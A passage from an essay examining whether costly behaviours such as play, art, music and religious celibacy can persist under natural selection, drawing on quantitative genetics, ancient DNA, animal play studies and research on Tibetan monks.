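The equation works only if conditions stay the same. If schools began to teach the pastime, people might spend more time on it even as the inherited tendency weakened. Heritability can change too. Stulp and colleagues argue that it has probably risen for some traits in industrial countries, because vaccination and universal health care have made people's environments more alike. When environments differ less, genes account for a larger share of the variation, and the same selection produces a bigger response. If parents pass on a habit only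 through upbringing, *h*² is zero and so is *R*.

### When chance outweighs selection

Genetic drift can outweigh selection against larger costs in smaller populations, because chance matters more when fewer individuals breed. Drift dominates when the cost, *s*, is smaller than about 1/(2*N*ₑ). Here *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of random change. It is usually far below the number of individuals alive.

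A common estimate of the effective size of the human population over most of prehistory is 10,000, which puts the threshold at 0.00005. If people have two children each, a disadvantage at the threshold means one fewer child for every 10,000 people with one copy. In Lenski's experiment the effective size was about 30 million, so even a disadvantage of one part in ten million would have been well above the threshold.

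Cartwright and colleagues simulated caves with a thousand fish. When the advantage of blindness was below the threshold, mutation and immigration determined how common blindness became, as if there had been no selection.

In humans, however, time limits selection more than chance does. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or some 10,700 generations. By the first formula, that is long enough for selection to reduce a variant's frequency from 90% to 10% only if the variant lowers fitness by at least 0.04%, which is eight times the drift threshold. A habit that lowers fitness by an amount between these two figures could still be common today, even though selection has acted steadily against it.

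### Three brakes on selection

Natural selection may fail to remove a behaviour that greatly reduces reproduction, even over a long time. One possible reason is a lack of heritable variation. People have probably kept Runner Ducks, which hardly fly, for over a thousand years. Yet *A transition toward flightlessness in Mallards* found that they have roughly the same flight muscles and feathers as their wild relatives, although the muscles take a lot of energy to maintain. Breeders can change a bird's wings quickly when they try to, so lack of time is probably not the whole explanation, according to the paper. One explanation it suggests for the feathers is low genetic diversity, possibly because strong selection for flight had used up the variation. Symons made a similar point about evolved drives. Keeping the muscles may also barely reduce the number of offspring a farm duck has, since its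 keeper feeds it.

A second reason removal can be slow is that genes often affect several traits, and a benefit in one can offset a harm in another, as with testosterone. This can also preserve an ability that seems to have no use, as it did in the bacteria in Lenski's experiment. Glucose enters the cell by a route that some other sugars share, and Leiby and Marx report that mutations improving this route also improved growth on those other sugars, which the bacteria had never encountered during the experiment. Shared genes can also speed up a loss, as they would have done in the cave fish if selection for better feeding destroyed their eyes.

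The third brake is new mutation, which can replace the copies of a harmful variant that selection removes in each generation. The variant settles at the frequency where removal and replacement balance. This is about *μ*/*s* if every copy does harm and about the square root of *μ*/*s* if the variant is recessive, where *μ* is the mutation rate and *s* is the cost. With a mutation rate of one in 100,000 and a cost of 1%, these frequencies are 0.1% and about 3%.

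Recurring mutation keeps a harmful variant of any one gene rare. But if a thousand genes could each suffer such a mutation, the average person would carry two of the variants that do harm in a single copy, and that number would not fall over time. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (Henneberg and Rühli, 2026) puts the number of new mutations in each fertilised egg at about a hundred, only a small proportion of which would harm any particular function. Mutation is a good explanation for costly conditions that a few people have, but not for a habit that nearly everyone shares, because at these rates it cannot keep a harmful variant common.

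Mutation is also slow to damage a population when selection stops. Henneberg and Rühli argue that birth control and fertility treatment have nearly ended selection on the biological capacity to have children, and their model predicts that by about 2300 nobody will be able to conceive naturally. But for each gene, the model adds the square root of *μ*/*s* to childlessness every generation, and a recessive variant takes a very long time to reach that level. Mutation adds only roughly *μ* in one generation, which at the rate they assume is a thousandth of a percentage point per gene, so the predicted decline is far too fast.

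### How much faster does culture change?

People can give up a costly habit, or take up a new one, by copying their neighbours, without any genetic change. Whether selection can keep up depends on how fast culture changes. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, made the first systematic comparison of the rates of cultural and biological evolution.

Perreault collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological record and compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The archaeological rates included changes in the thickness of pots, the length of arrowheads and the depth of houses dug into the ground. All the rates were in darwins, a unit of proportional change. If a measurement goes from *x*₁ to *x*₂ over Δ*t* million years, the rate is (ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁)/Δ*t*.

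Cultural and biological change both look slower when measured over longer periods. Arrowheads may become longer for a century and shorter for the next, so the changes cancel out, and many traits stop changing once they work well. Perreault therefore compared rates over equal periods instead of simply comparing averages. In one year, a typical artefact changed by 2.2% and a typical animal trait by 1.4%. Over a thousand years, the figures were 42% and 6%.

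The animals that biologists can observe over a few months or years are mostly short-lived species, which can evolve much faster than people. When Perreault measured change per generation, with a human generation set at twenty years, culture changed faster than animals evolved over every period in the data.

Perreault acknowledges that the figures have limits. The sizes of pots and arrowheads may be a poor guide to how fast norms or institutions change. The data may also miss the fastest changes, because when the tools at a site change abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the inhabitants had a new idea or new people had moved in. Culture can also change slowly; Japanese smiths, for example, have made swords in essentially the same way for nearly 700 years.

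Later work complicates this picture. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes an archaeological record in which long periods of little change alternate with short bursts, and in which people sometimes lost many of their skills. In *The pace of modern culture*, Ben Lambert and colleagues (2020) found that pop songs, novels, cars and medical papers changed about as fast as many animal populations do. Those animals have short generations, however, so this gives no reason to think that human genes could change that fast.

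### Has selection acted on people since farming began?

Many evolutionary psychologists attribute evolutionary mismatch in humans to this difference in speed. According to their adaptive-lag argument, culture has changed too quickly for genes to follow since people took up farming. Some people go further, such as the broadcaster David Attenborough, whom Stulp and colleagues quote as saying that humans "stopped natural selection" once they could raise 90 to 95% of their babies.

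Stulp and colleagues reply that survival is only one part of fitness, and that people still differ in how many children they have. Low mortality can reduce the opportunity for selection, but can't remove that opportunity while these differences remain and are partly genetic. They add that other researchers think farming made selection stronger, because new diets, diseases and ways of life changed which variants were useful.

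Farming began about 12,000 years ago, or some 430 generations. A variant that began to reduce fitness by 1% at that time could have fallen from a frequency of 90% to 10% by now. One that reduced fitness by 0.1% would still be at about 85%. Whether selection has had enough time therefore depends on how harmful the variant is, and the general claim that 12,000 years is too short is wrong.

Researchers can now observe such changes directly in DNA from ancient skeletons. Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues reported the largest scan to date in a 2024 preprint, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA*. They searched the DNA of 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years, and of 6,510 present-day people, for variants that became steadily more or less common. They found 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably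 acted. In 2015, Iain Mathieson and colleagues had found twelve such places using 230 ancient genomes.

One of the variants raises the risk of tuberculosis. Its frequency rose from about 2% to 9% between 5,500 and 3,000 years ago, and selection has since reduced it to about 3%. Applying the formula to this fall suggests that each copy reduced fitness by around 1%. The variant was evidently useful at first, or was inherited with something useful, but later became harmful, perhaps because tuberculosis spread.

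Traits influenced by many genes also changed. Genetic scores that predict body fat in people today fell by about one standard deviation over ten thousand years. That is less than three thousandths of a standard deviation per generation, so selection too weak to detect in most studies of living families can still matter over a few hundred generations.

The best-known case is the ability to digest milk. In most people, as in other mammals, the body makes much less lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar, after early childhood. Gene variants that keep production going have spread in several populations with a history of dairying. Joachim Burger and colleagues (2020) found that the European variant made up only about 7% of the gene copies in people who died in a battle in northern Germany around 1200 BC. Most people in the region now have it, and the team estimated its selective advantage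 at around 6%, which is very large. People had been drinking milk for thousands of years before the variant became common.

Large migrations, as well as selection, changed the frequency of genetic variants in Europe. Akbari and colleagues allowed for this statistically, but some of their signals may still be wrong. Scores built from the DNA of living people may also predict less well for people who lived ten thousand years ago. The clearest results from these scans concern disease, diet and skin colour, so they are little evidence of whether selection changed anyone's taste for music or games.

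Human evolution therefore continued after farming began, and the strong form of the lag argument, which says it more or less stopped then, is wrong. A few hundred generations are enough to replace one version of an enzyme's genetic switch with another, or to make an existing drive somewhat stronger or weaker. A weaker form of the argument survives, because a few hundred generations are probably far too few to build a complicated new drive from nothing, such as a desire for inclusive fitness itself.

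Lag is a much less convincing explanation for older habits. Fifty thousand years is nearly 1,800 generations, long enough for a variant that lowered fitness by 0.25% to fall from a frequency of 90% to 10%. If people already had a habit then and it is still nearly universal, probably either its net harm to fitness has been smaller than that, or one of the brakes on selection has kept it from disappearing.

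## Are play and art costly leftovers, or do they pay for themselves?

Play and art are so old that evolutionary lag is a poor explanation for either. A cave painting on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi is at least 51,200 years old, and people in southern Germany made flutes from bone and ivory about 40,000 years ago. Play is almost certainly much older than our species, because rats, seals, deer and monkeys also play. If either habit greatly reduces reproductive success on balance, and individuals vary in it for genetic reasons, selection should have made it less common long ago.

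### How biologists recognise play

Many biologists identify play using five criteria that Gordon Burghardt set out in 2005 and that *Animal play and animal welfare* (Held and Špinka, 2011) summarises. Play does not fully serve the animal's current survival, and the animal finds it rewarding in itself. It differs from the serious version of the behaviour in form or timing. The animal repeats it, though not as rigidly as a caged animal paces. It begins when the animal is relaxed and faces no immediate threat.

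*Playing on the Edge of the Sea* (Llamazares-Martín and Palagi) gives the example of a sea lion pup that climbs on its mother and bites her. The pup gains nothing from this at the time. It starts the game itself, repeats it many times, and stops as it grows older. It plays only when its mother's milk has met its needs.

By the second criterion, play is done for its own sake, and experiments support this. Held and Špinka describe young chimpanzees that learned to press levers for food or for company. They worked as hard for a chance to play as for fresh fruit, their favourite food, and harder than for ordinary chow. But the first criterion refers only to current survival, so play could meet it and still bring benefits later.

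### What play costs

The best-known evidence that play is dangerous comes from sea lions hunting South American fur seal pups. In a 1991 study that Llamazares-Martín and Palagi describe, Harcourt counted 102 attacks on young fur seals. Sea lions killed 26 of the seals, 85% of them while the pups were playing in tidal pools.

The danger of play depends on how long the pups spend in the pools. If they played there for a tenth of the time, an hour of play would be about fifty times as dangerous as an hour of anything else. The average pup's risk also depends on the size of the colony, since twenty-two deaths would be a heavy loss among a hundred pups but a small one among several thousand.

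Play also takes time and energy. *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* (Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that adolescent animals can spend more than 20% of their time playing. Paul Martin estimated in 1984 that kittens use 4% to 9% of their daily energy on play. Research cited by Llamazares-Martín and Palagi found that young Assamese macaques that run and climb more in play grow more slowly, and that the effect is greater in males, which play more than females.

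If play is expensive, animals should do less of it when food is short. Most do, as these examples from Held and Špinka show:

| Animals | Change in food | Change in play |
|---|---|---|
| Free-living rhesus monkeys | Acute shortage for 22 days | Fell to about a seventeenth |
| White-tailed deer fawns | A third less milk | Fell by 35% |
| Young rats | No food for 24 hours | Pinning a playmate fell to about a third |
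| Free-ranging meerkats | Extra food from researchers | More than doubled |
| Kittens | Less milk and maternal care | Rose |

Animals may also change how they play. When the rains were poor in Ethiopia, gelada baboons wrestled less and spent more of their playtime on objects and gentle biting, which take less effort.

Adult chimpanzees in Kibale also played more when their diet contained more high-quality fruit. In *Ecological variation in adult social play reveals a hidden cost of motherhood*, Sabbi, Kurilla and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 4,000 bouts of play involving adults, recorded over ten years. When the diet was poor, most adult play fell almost to zero, but mothers kept playing with their offspring.

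Some researchers conclude that animals play because they have time and energy to spare, not because they urgently need to. If so, the time and energy that play uses exaggerate how much it reduces fitness. A well-fed fawn that runs in circles for ten minutes may lose only ten minutes of rest. Animals also seem to play less when playing would reduce their fitness more, which makes play look less like a leftover that selection has ignored. But a hungry animal may simply be too weak to play, in which case the pattern needs no special explanation.

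Weakness does not explain why the kittens played more. Patrick Bateson and colleagues, who did those experiments, argued that a mother who provides less is a sign of hard conditions, in which kittens would have to become independent sooner. It would then make sense to play more while they still had food, protection and siblings to play with. The chimpanzee mothers' behaviour also suggests that play benefits the young, although a mother may just be giving in to a persistent infant.

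### Does playing help animals survive and breed?

Robert and Johanna Fagen studied young brown bears at Pack Creek in Alaska from 1985 to 1994 and reported that those that played more were more likely to survive to independence (*Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears, Ursus arctos*, 2009). In a population of feral horses, foals that played more survived better and were in better condition as yearlings, even though they stopped suckling earlier.

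Play itself may not improve survival, because well-fed, healthy animals play more and would survive better anyway. Fagen and Fagen checked for this with regression and found that the bears' condition, litter size, salmon supply and differences between mothers did not fully explain the association between play and survival. But they could control only for what they could measure, and a cub with a hidden infection might both play less and die sooner. Among the horses, mares whose foals played more lost more condition, and a mare in poor condition may produce fewer foals later. A complete estimate of play's effect on inclusive fitness would have to subtract those missing foals from the benefit.

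An experiment can avoid the first difficulty by preventing play in some animals and not in others. Most such experiments have kept young rats alone, which deprives them of company as well as play. Marquardt and colleagues prevented play without removing company by dividing a cage with a clear plastic barrier containing 98 small holes, so that two young rats could see, hear, smell and touch each other but not wrestle. Other rats lived alone, and a control group lived in ordinary pairs. The barrier stayed in place for two weeks in one version of the experiment and about three and a half weeks in another. All the rats then lived in normal company until the researchers tested them as adults. The experiments used 196 rats in total.

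Males that had grown up behind the barrier showed less sexual behaviour as adults. After the shorter deprivation, their rate of mounting females was about 0.6 standard deviations below the controls' rate. After the longer one, the number of mounts was lower by a similar amount, and the share of males that ejaculated was below the researchers' benchmark of 90%. Females' sexual behaviour did not measurably change, and neither sex became more anxious or worse at remembering objects. Marquardt and colleagues also describe the deprived males as more aggressive, but the difference from controls was statistically clear only for those that had lived alone.

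A male rat that mates less will usually father fewer pups, so this is more direct evidence about fitness than a test of memory. But most groups had only about ten to fourteen rats, and the researchers observed mating for twenty minutes at a time and did not count pups. Other experiments have found less. *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour*, a study of a gene linked to autism and schizophrenia, reports only modest effects from keeping young rats alone during the three weeks when they play most.

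These experiments compare normal play with none, but selection in the wild acts on smaller differences, between animals that play a lot and animals that play slightly less. The review *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* describes isolated rats that were slow to change their behaviour when researchers switched which response earned a reward. One hour of play a day partly prevented this. If the first hour provides most of the benefit, a fourth could still not be worth the time.

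The most intuitive idea, that play fighting trains animals for real fights, has the weakest evidence. *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression* notes that studies of hamsters, meerkats, marmots and pigs have produced conflicting results on whether play fighting affects later contests.

### Why not practise by doing the real thing?

Play may provide practice, but an animal could also learn to forage by foraging, and would get food as well. Mallpress and Špinka (2023), in *The practicality of practice*, modelled when play could still be worthwhile. In their model, a young mammal repeatedly chooses between foraging, playing and resting until it reaches maturity. In the standard settings, play uses three units of energy and foraging two. Play brings in no food, and each turn has a 0.5 probability of improving the animal's skill, compared with 0.8 for foraging.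 Play's one advantage is a lower risk of being killed by a predator, which is 0.0002 per turn, compared with 0.002 for foraging.

The model works backwards from maturity. For every combination of age, energy and skill, it calculates which choice gives the animal the best chance of reproducing, assuming it will also choose well later. Play was the best choice in many situations, despite being more tiring and worse practice. When the skill was foraging, play was worthwhile only in a narrow range of conditions. It did better when the skill directly improved reproduction. But if foraging trained that skill too, animals spent at least 5% of their spare time playing only when play was no more than half as dangerous as foraging.

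Harcourt's fur seals show that real play is not always safe. Mallpress and Špinka also admit that any model of this kind has to assume the benefit it sets out to explain, so theirs shows only that play could be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. They mention another model in which play with no direct benefit evolves because the animals that play use up resources their competitors need.

*The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* explains the persistence of play by the principle that its benefits must outweigh its costs. This is a reasonable working assumption in biology, but relying on it here would beg the question, because the bold persistence inference contradicts it.

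The evidence that play increases fitness overall is fairly good for young mammals, and strongest for male rats. Laboratory strains of rats differ in how much they play, so selection has had genetic variation to work with. No study shows that animals that play have fewer descendants than similar animals that do not, so play does not meet the first condition, a net loss of fitness. The evidence for people is thinner, because researchers cannot ethically raise children without play and no comparable experiment exists on adult play.

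### How waste can be useful

Art needs a different explanation, because adults produce much of it and it often has no obvious link to any practical skill. Bostrom explained it as a costly signal, an idea the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed for animals in 1975, using the peacock's tail as an example.

Suppose that peahens have healthier chicks if they mate with healthy males, but cannot inspect a male's health directly. If males could look healthy without effort or risk, all of them would, and the hens would learn nothing from it. Now suppose that a long tail attracts enough hens to give a male three extra chicks over his life. Growing and carrying the tail reduces a healthy male's chicks by one, but a sickly male's by four, because he is more likely to starve or be killed by a predator. Overall, a healthy male has two more chicks with a long tail than without one, and a sickly male has one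 fewer. Only healthy males therefore grow long tails, and a hen that prefers them gets a healthy mate.

More generally, let *B* be what a male gains when hens believe the display, *c*ₕ what the display costs a healthy male and *c*ₛ what it costs a sickly one. The display is reliable when

*c*ₕ < *B* < *c*ₛ

If a mutation let every male grow the tail without any burden, sickly males would grow it too, and hens would have no reason to prefer it. The tail is a sign of health because some males cannot bear the burden of growing it, so selection does not remove that burden the way it removed the unused ribose genes in Lenski's bacteria.

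The formula requires the display to be too burdensome for a cheat, but it may take an honest signaller very little effort. A fluent joke, for example, is easy for a witty person and almost impossible for a dull one. Costly signalling therefore doesn't imply that artists must suffer for their art.

The display may still be wasteful for the population. If every male's tail were half as long, hens could still rank the males in the same order, and the males would live longer. But if only one male had a shorter tail, he would lose mates. Selection among individuals can therefore maintain a burden that the species would be better off without.

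The evidence that peahens prefer males with showier trains is mixed. Marion Petrie and colleagues reported in 1991 that peacocks with more eyespots on their trains mated more often. Mariko Takahashi and colleagues observed a feral population in Japan for seven years and reported in 2008 that they had found no such preference.

Bostrom suggests that people's displays can advertise intelligence, status, wealth or the quality of their allies. One of his examples is the potlatch, a ceremony of the Kwakiutl of north-western America. Rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own property, so a chief with little to spare could not have kept up.

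### What is music for?

In *The Mating Mind* (2000), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that music, ornament and storytelling are costly signals that show possible mates the artist is healthy, skilled and clever. If Miller is right, good artists should have more mates, artistic ability should correlate with other signs of quality, and people should produce most when competition for mates is strongest. Miller had earlier counted jazz albums, paintings and books, and found that men had produced far more of them than women and that most were made in early and middle adulthood. This fits the theory, but men have also had better access to training and publishers, and people in many other occupations are most productive at similar ages.

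Researchers have tested these ideas on music more than on the other arts. Samuel Mehr and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of music in credible signaling*, doubt that music evolved to attract mates and propose that it evolved as a signal to rival groups and to infants. Performing a complicated song or dance together takes long rehearsal, so a good performance is credible evidence that the group would also act together in a fight. Infants benefit from more attention than their parents are selected to give, and cannot easily tell whether their parents are attending. Singing is credible evidence of attention because the singer must be awake, nearby and not busy talking to somebody else. The theory predicts that parents everywhere sing to infants in a recognisable style that calms them, and that groups perform for outsiders.

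*Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, by Patrick Savage and colleagues (2021), argues that musical abilities and customs evolved together because they helped people form larger and closer groups. Monkeys and apes maintain friendships by grooming one partner at a time, but dozens of people can sing or dance together. If so, people who move or sing in time should trust and help each other more. Reneeta Mogan and colleagues (2017) combined 42 studies of synchronised movement and found positive effects on cooperation and feelings of closeness. These effects appeared soon after the activity and do not show that groups that made music raised more children.

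Steven Pinker took the opposite view in *How the Mind Works* (1997), calling music "auditory cheesecake". Cheesecake satisfies our evolved tastes for sugar and fat, and Pinker suggests that music similarly stimulates mental abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech, recognising emotional cries and separating one sound from another. If so, the brain should contain little machinery specific to music, and musical people should have no reproductive advantage.

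This is a by-product explanation of the kind that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin defended in their 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Setting a dome on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces where the arches meet. In St Mark's in Venice, artists filled these spaces with mosaics that fit so well that the spaces look as if they were designed for them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists too readily invented a purpose for every trait. A by-product can still acquire a function later, as these spaces did, and Gould and Lewontin did not claim otherwise.

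### How universal is it?

*Universality and diversity in human song* (Mehr and colleagues, 2019) found music in the ethnographies of all 315 societies it checked. It also compared recordings from many parts of the world and found that dance songs, lullabies, healing songs and love songs each had some typical features in common across regions.

Universality doesn't help us choose among the four accounts, because all of them predict it. Nor does it show that the details of a behaviour are inherited, since people everywhere cook but learn their recipes. An exception is more useful. Manvir Singh and Kim Hill reported in 2025 that decades of fieldwork among the Northern Aché of Paraguay had found no dancing and no singing to infants, although individuals did sing. Singh and Hill think that the Aché's ancestors probably had both customs and lost them, perhaps when the population became very small.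 The Aché continued to raise children without lullabies. People evidently have to learn these customs from one another, even if they inherit something that makes music enjoyable.

### Do musical people have more children?

Researchers can estimate heritability by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half as much of their genetic variation. Giacomo Bignardi and colleagues (2025) compared more than 9,000 Swedish twins and attributed about 54% of the variation in their enjoyment of music to genetic differences. Most of these genetic effects were separate from those on how well people perceive music or how much they enjoy other rewards.

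This result counts against one version of the by-product account, in which selection could not have removed music because music is as inseparable from language or the general capacity for pleasure as a navel is from an umbilical cord. Some people care little for music but enjoy the rest of life normally, and the difference is partly genetic, so selection had variation to act on.

A few studies have directly tested whether sexual selection favoured musicians or other artists. Daniel Nettle and Helen Clegg (2006) surveyed 425 British adults, including many poets and visual artists, and found that those more seriously involved in poetry or art reported more sexual partners. This supports Geoffrey Miller's proposal that art evolved partly to attract mates, but more partners does not necessarily mean more children, especially where contraception is available.

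In *Did sexual selection shape human music?* (2015), Miriam Mosing and colleagues put Miller's predictions to a harder test with over 10,000 Swedish twins. They compared musical aptitude and achievement with number of sexual partners, age at first intercourse and number of children. Most of the associations were indistinguishable from zero or slightly opposite to what Miller predicted. Musical people did tend to be more intelligent, as Miller would expect, but this doesn't help his theory much if musicality didn't attract mates.

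The Swedish results are the best evidence against sexual display as the main function of music today. They are less informative about the Pleistocene, when there was no recorded music and a good singer might have been the best that anyone nearby had ever heard. They provide almost no evidence against the accounts based on infants and groups, because those benefits would go to children who survived or to whole bands, and would not show up in a count of a singer's own sexual partners.

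### If art is a by-product, was it ever expensive?

If Pinker is right and music has never had a function, an evening of singing still uses people's time and energy. How much they lose by it depends on what they would otherwise have done. Polly Wiessner (2014) compared daytime and firelit conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa. Stories took up 6% of the daytime conversations and 81% of those at night. Tracking antelope or digging roots is hard in the dark, so stories told then displace very little work. People who make music at the same hours would, like well-fed fawns, be using time that has few better uses.

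The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how large the net cost could have been. The German flutes are about 1,400 generations old. Take the heritability of musical enjoyment as 0.5, and suppose that steady selection against it has lowered the average by two standard deviations since then. The average person today would then enjoy music less than about 98% of the flute-makers' contemporaries did. To produce even this large change, the selection differential *S* need only have been

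*S* = 2/(1,400 × 0.5) ≈ 0.003 standard deviations per generation

People whose fondness for music was one standard deviation above average would have had about 0.3% fewer children. If the average was two surviving children, that is one fewer child for every 175 such people.

Heritability may have been different in the past, and selection may have changed direction several times. We also don't know how much the flute-makers enjoyed their flutes. Still, the calculation shows that even a small disadvantage, if steady, would have made a noticeable difference. To use music as the anomaly in the bold persistence inference, someone would have to show that it had a larger net disadvantage than this over most of that time and that people love it as much as ever. None of the studies of musicians comes close to showing this. A habit with a much smaller disadvantage could have persisted because selection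 had too little time to remove it or because of genetic drift.

Painting and carving are harder to judge, because there is less evidence about who inherits a taste for them and how that taste affects family size. Nothing so far suggests that they were worse for reproduction than music was.

### What follows if they pay

If play or art helps creatures reproduce more than it hinders them, its survival supports Beren's claim that selection can favour things creatures do for their own sake, but not the stronger claim that selection leaves wasteful behaviour in place. A young rat cannot learn by trial and error that wrestling this week will help it mate in two months. If the wrestling is useful, though, selection can favour rats that enjoy it now. The same is largely true of a child learning the flute, if music brings benefits in adulthood.

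Selection can also make such a drive depend on conditions. The adult chimpanzees at Kibale seem to like playing with one another, but they almost stop when good fruit is scarce.

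## How can lifelong celibacy persist?

Vowed celibacy looks like the best candidate for the anomaly that the bold persistence inference needs, because a monk who keeps his vow never has a child, whereas a musician can still raise a large family. Vowed celibacy is also widespread, with forms in Christianity, Buddhism, Hinduism, Jainism and Sufi Islam. But inclusive fitness includes a person's effect on relatives, so to work out how much fitness a monk loses, we also need to know how many more children his brothers and sisters have because he is a monk.

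### Two nephews or one grandchild

Hamilton's rule, which came up earlier in the example of a woman deciding whether to help her brother, shows how large this benefit has to be. In the notation of *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the rule is

*rb* − *c* > 0

For a celibate man, *c* is the number of children he gives up and *b* is the number of extra children his brother has as a result. Because *r* is one half for full brothers, he needs two extra nephews or nieces to break even on each child he gives up.

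A celibate man's parents each share a quarter of their genes with every grandchild, whichever son is the father. For them, one extra grandchild from his brother makes up for each one they don't have because of his celibacy.

Suppose a younger son would have two children if he married, and his brother would have three more children if he inherited the whole farm instead of half. If the younger son becomes a monk, his parents gain one grandchild overall. But he is related to his own children by a half and to his brother's by only a quarter, so, weighted by relatedness, he loses 1 and gains 0.75. Selection would therefore favour parents who sent him to the monastery and sons who resisted going. The same conflict arises whenever the brother's extra children outnumber the children the monk gives up, but are fewer than twice as many. In a 1974 paper on conflict between parents and offspring, the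 biologist Robert Trivers suggested that religious celibacy might be an example.

### Monks and their brothers in western China

In *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (2022), Micheletti, Ge and colleagues tested this idea among Amdo Tibetans in Gansu Province, who farm and herd yaks and sheep. Families there often sent a son to the local monastery, usually when he was between seven and ten, and about 15% of local males are monks. Property passes mainly from father to son, and the eldest son usually inherits the household. Monks are mostly younger sons and inherit nothing.

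In 2017 the researchers interviewed the heads of 530 households in 21 villages. They collected information on 3,591 living people, including 268 monks and five nuns, and on 3,378 people who had died. They used this information to build family trees, then compared the families of men with and without monks among their close relatives, allowing for decade of birth, village, distance from the county capital and the number of yaks the household owned.

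The table also includes three comparisons that the team added in its reply to critics, *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2023). A ratio above 1 means that people with a monk in the family had more children or grandchildren.

| Who had a monk in the family | People compared | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a monk brother (children) | 934 | 1.75 | 1.39 to 2.20 |
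| First-born men with one younger brother (children) | 134 | 1.59 | 1.12 to 2.27 |
| Women with a monk brother-in-law (children) | 929 | 1.24 | 1.07 to 1.43 |
| Fathers of at least one child (grandchildren) | 2,269 | 1.15 | 1.04 to 1.27 |
| Fathers of at least one son (grandchildren) | 1,195 | 1.16 | 1.01 to 1.33 |
| Fathers of at least two sons (grandchildren) | 236 | 1.14 | 0.86 to 1.51 |

Men with a monk brother had about as many children as men with no brothers. This suggests that monks' brothers benefited from having no rival for the inheritance. If a monk's prestige had also helped, his brothers should have had more children than only sons did. Sisters of monks had no clear advantage, although that comparison included only 174 women.

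### Do the parents really gain?

von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, objected that the grandfather comparisons included the wrong men. Monks are rarely first-born, so a man with fewer than two sons was very unlikely to have a monk among them. The critics suspected that such men had more daughters, and that daughters in this sample had fewer children than sons. Micheletti and colleagues replied that the women had about as many children as the men, but they ran the comparison the critics had asked for, among fathers of at least two sons. The estimate hardly changed, but with only 236 men it is compatible with anything from 14% fewer grandchildren to 51% more.

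The critics also pointed out that 1.75 is less than 2. If a couple have two sons and one becomes a monk, the other would need twice as many children to make up for it. Micheletti and colleagues answered that younger sons have fewer children anyway. Among non-monks with a brother, first-borns had 1.08 children on average and younger brothers had 0.45.

On these figures, two lay sons would give their parents 1.08 + 0.45 = 1.53 grandchildren. If the younger becomes a monk and the elder has 1.59 times as many children, the parents have 1.72 grandchildren. The monk gives up 0.45 of a child, while his brother's 0.64 extra children each count half as much to him as his own would, for a total of 0.32. His parents therefore gain slightly while he loses, as Trivers suspected.

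But this estimate is rough. The sample includes men who were only about 17 in 2017, so many of the younger brothers may have had children since. The average for first-borns also seems to include men who already had a monk brother, which would make the benefit look larger than it is. Correcting for both could turn the parents' small gain into a small loss.

Another possible explanation is that prosperous families send more sons to monasteries and would have had more grandchildren anyway. The researchers found that the number of yaks made no significant difference to family size, but they knew only how many yaks each household had at the time of the interviews, not when the boy left home. They argue that wealth had varied less than one might expect, because the government redistributed livestock according to household size in the early 1980s. This argument is good for boys who left soon afterwards,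 but weaker for those who left twenty years later.

Having a monk in the family may also have contributed to present wealth. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Monks relax sibling competition over parental resources in Tibetan populations*, found that men in this population with a monk brother were wealthier than men whose brothers were all laymen. If they were wealthier because there were fewer heirs, controlling for wealth would hide part of the benefit of having a monk brother.

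A later study gives some reason to suspect that the families differed in other ways. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality*, followed 713 Amdo Tibetans aged 50 or over for seven years. After adjustment for age, yaks, spending and other factors, those with a monk in the household died at about a third of the rate of the others. Only 54 people died, so the true difference could be much smaller. Having one fewer heir seems unlikely to affect survival so strongly, so households that sent monks may have been healthier or more secure to begin with.

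Micheletti and colleagues add that the theory can be right even if fathers of monks don't have more grandchildren. If every family has already sent as many sons as suits it, sending one more would bring no gain, and fathers with and without monk sons should have equally many grandchildren. The theory is therefore hard to test, since both a benefit and no difference would fit it. But the distinction matters little for the bold persistence inference, which depends on a clear loss, and none of the comparisons shows one.

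### What if the boy decides?

Micheletti and colleagues also built a mathematical model of villages in which men compete for a limited number of chances to marry. A man who becomes a monk leaves more chances for the other men. If celibacy only reduces competition in the village as a whole, selection never favours it in the model, whoever decides that he becomes a monk, because the men who benefit may be unrelated to him.

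Selection can favour it if monks make their own brothers more likely to marry. Let *b* now be the benefit to the brothers and *c* the cost to the monk, both measured as changes in the chance of marrying. Let *k* be the monk's average relatedness to the men who compete with his brothers for wives. If boys decide for themselves, selection favours more celibacy when

*b*(*r* − *k*) > *c*(1 − *k*)

If none of the competitors are relatives, *k* is zero and the condition reduces to Hamilton's rule. If *k* is 0.1 and the brothers are full brothers, the benefit must be at least 2.25 times the cost, because some of the brothers' extra marriages replace marriages the monk's cousins would have made. If parents decide, the condition is *b* > *c*, since they are equally related to all their sons.

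As monks become more common, a man gains less of an advantage from having a monk brother, because more of his rivals have one too. A boy who enters the monastery also gives up more, because he would have faced fewer competitors outside it. The share of monks therefore settles at a minority. According to the paper's abstract, selection can favour such a minority only if parents decide, but in the model some celibacy can also evolve when boys decide, though monks are then much rarer. In an article for The Conversation, two of the researchers point out that boys who later left the monastery faced dishonour, which would have helped parents enforce their decision.

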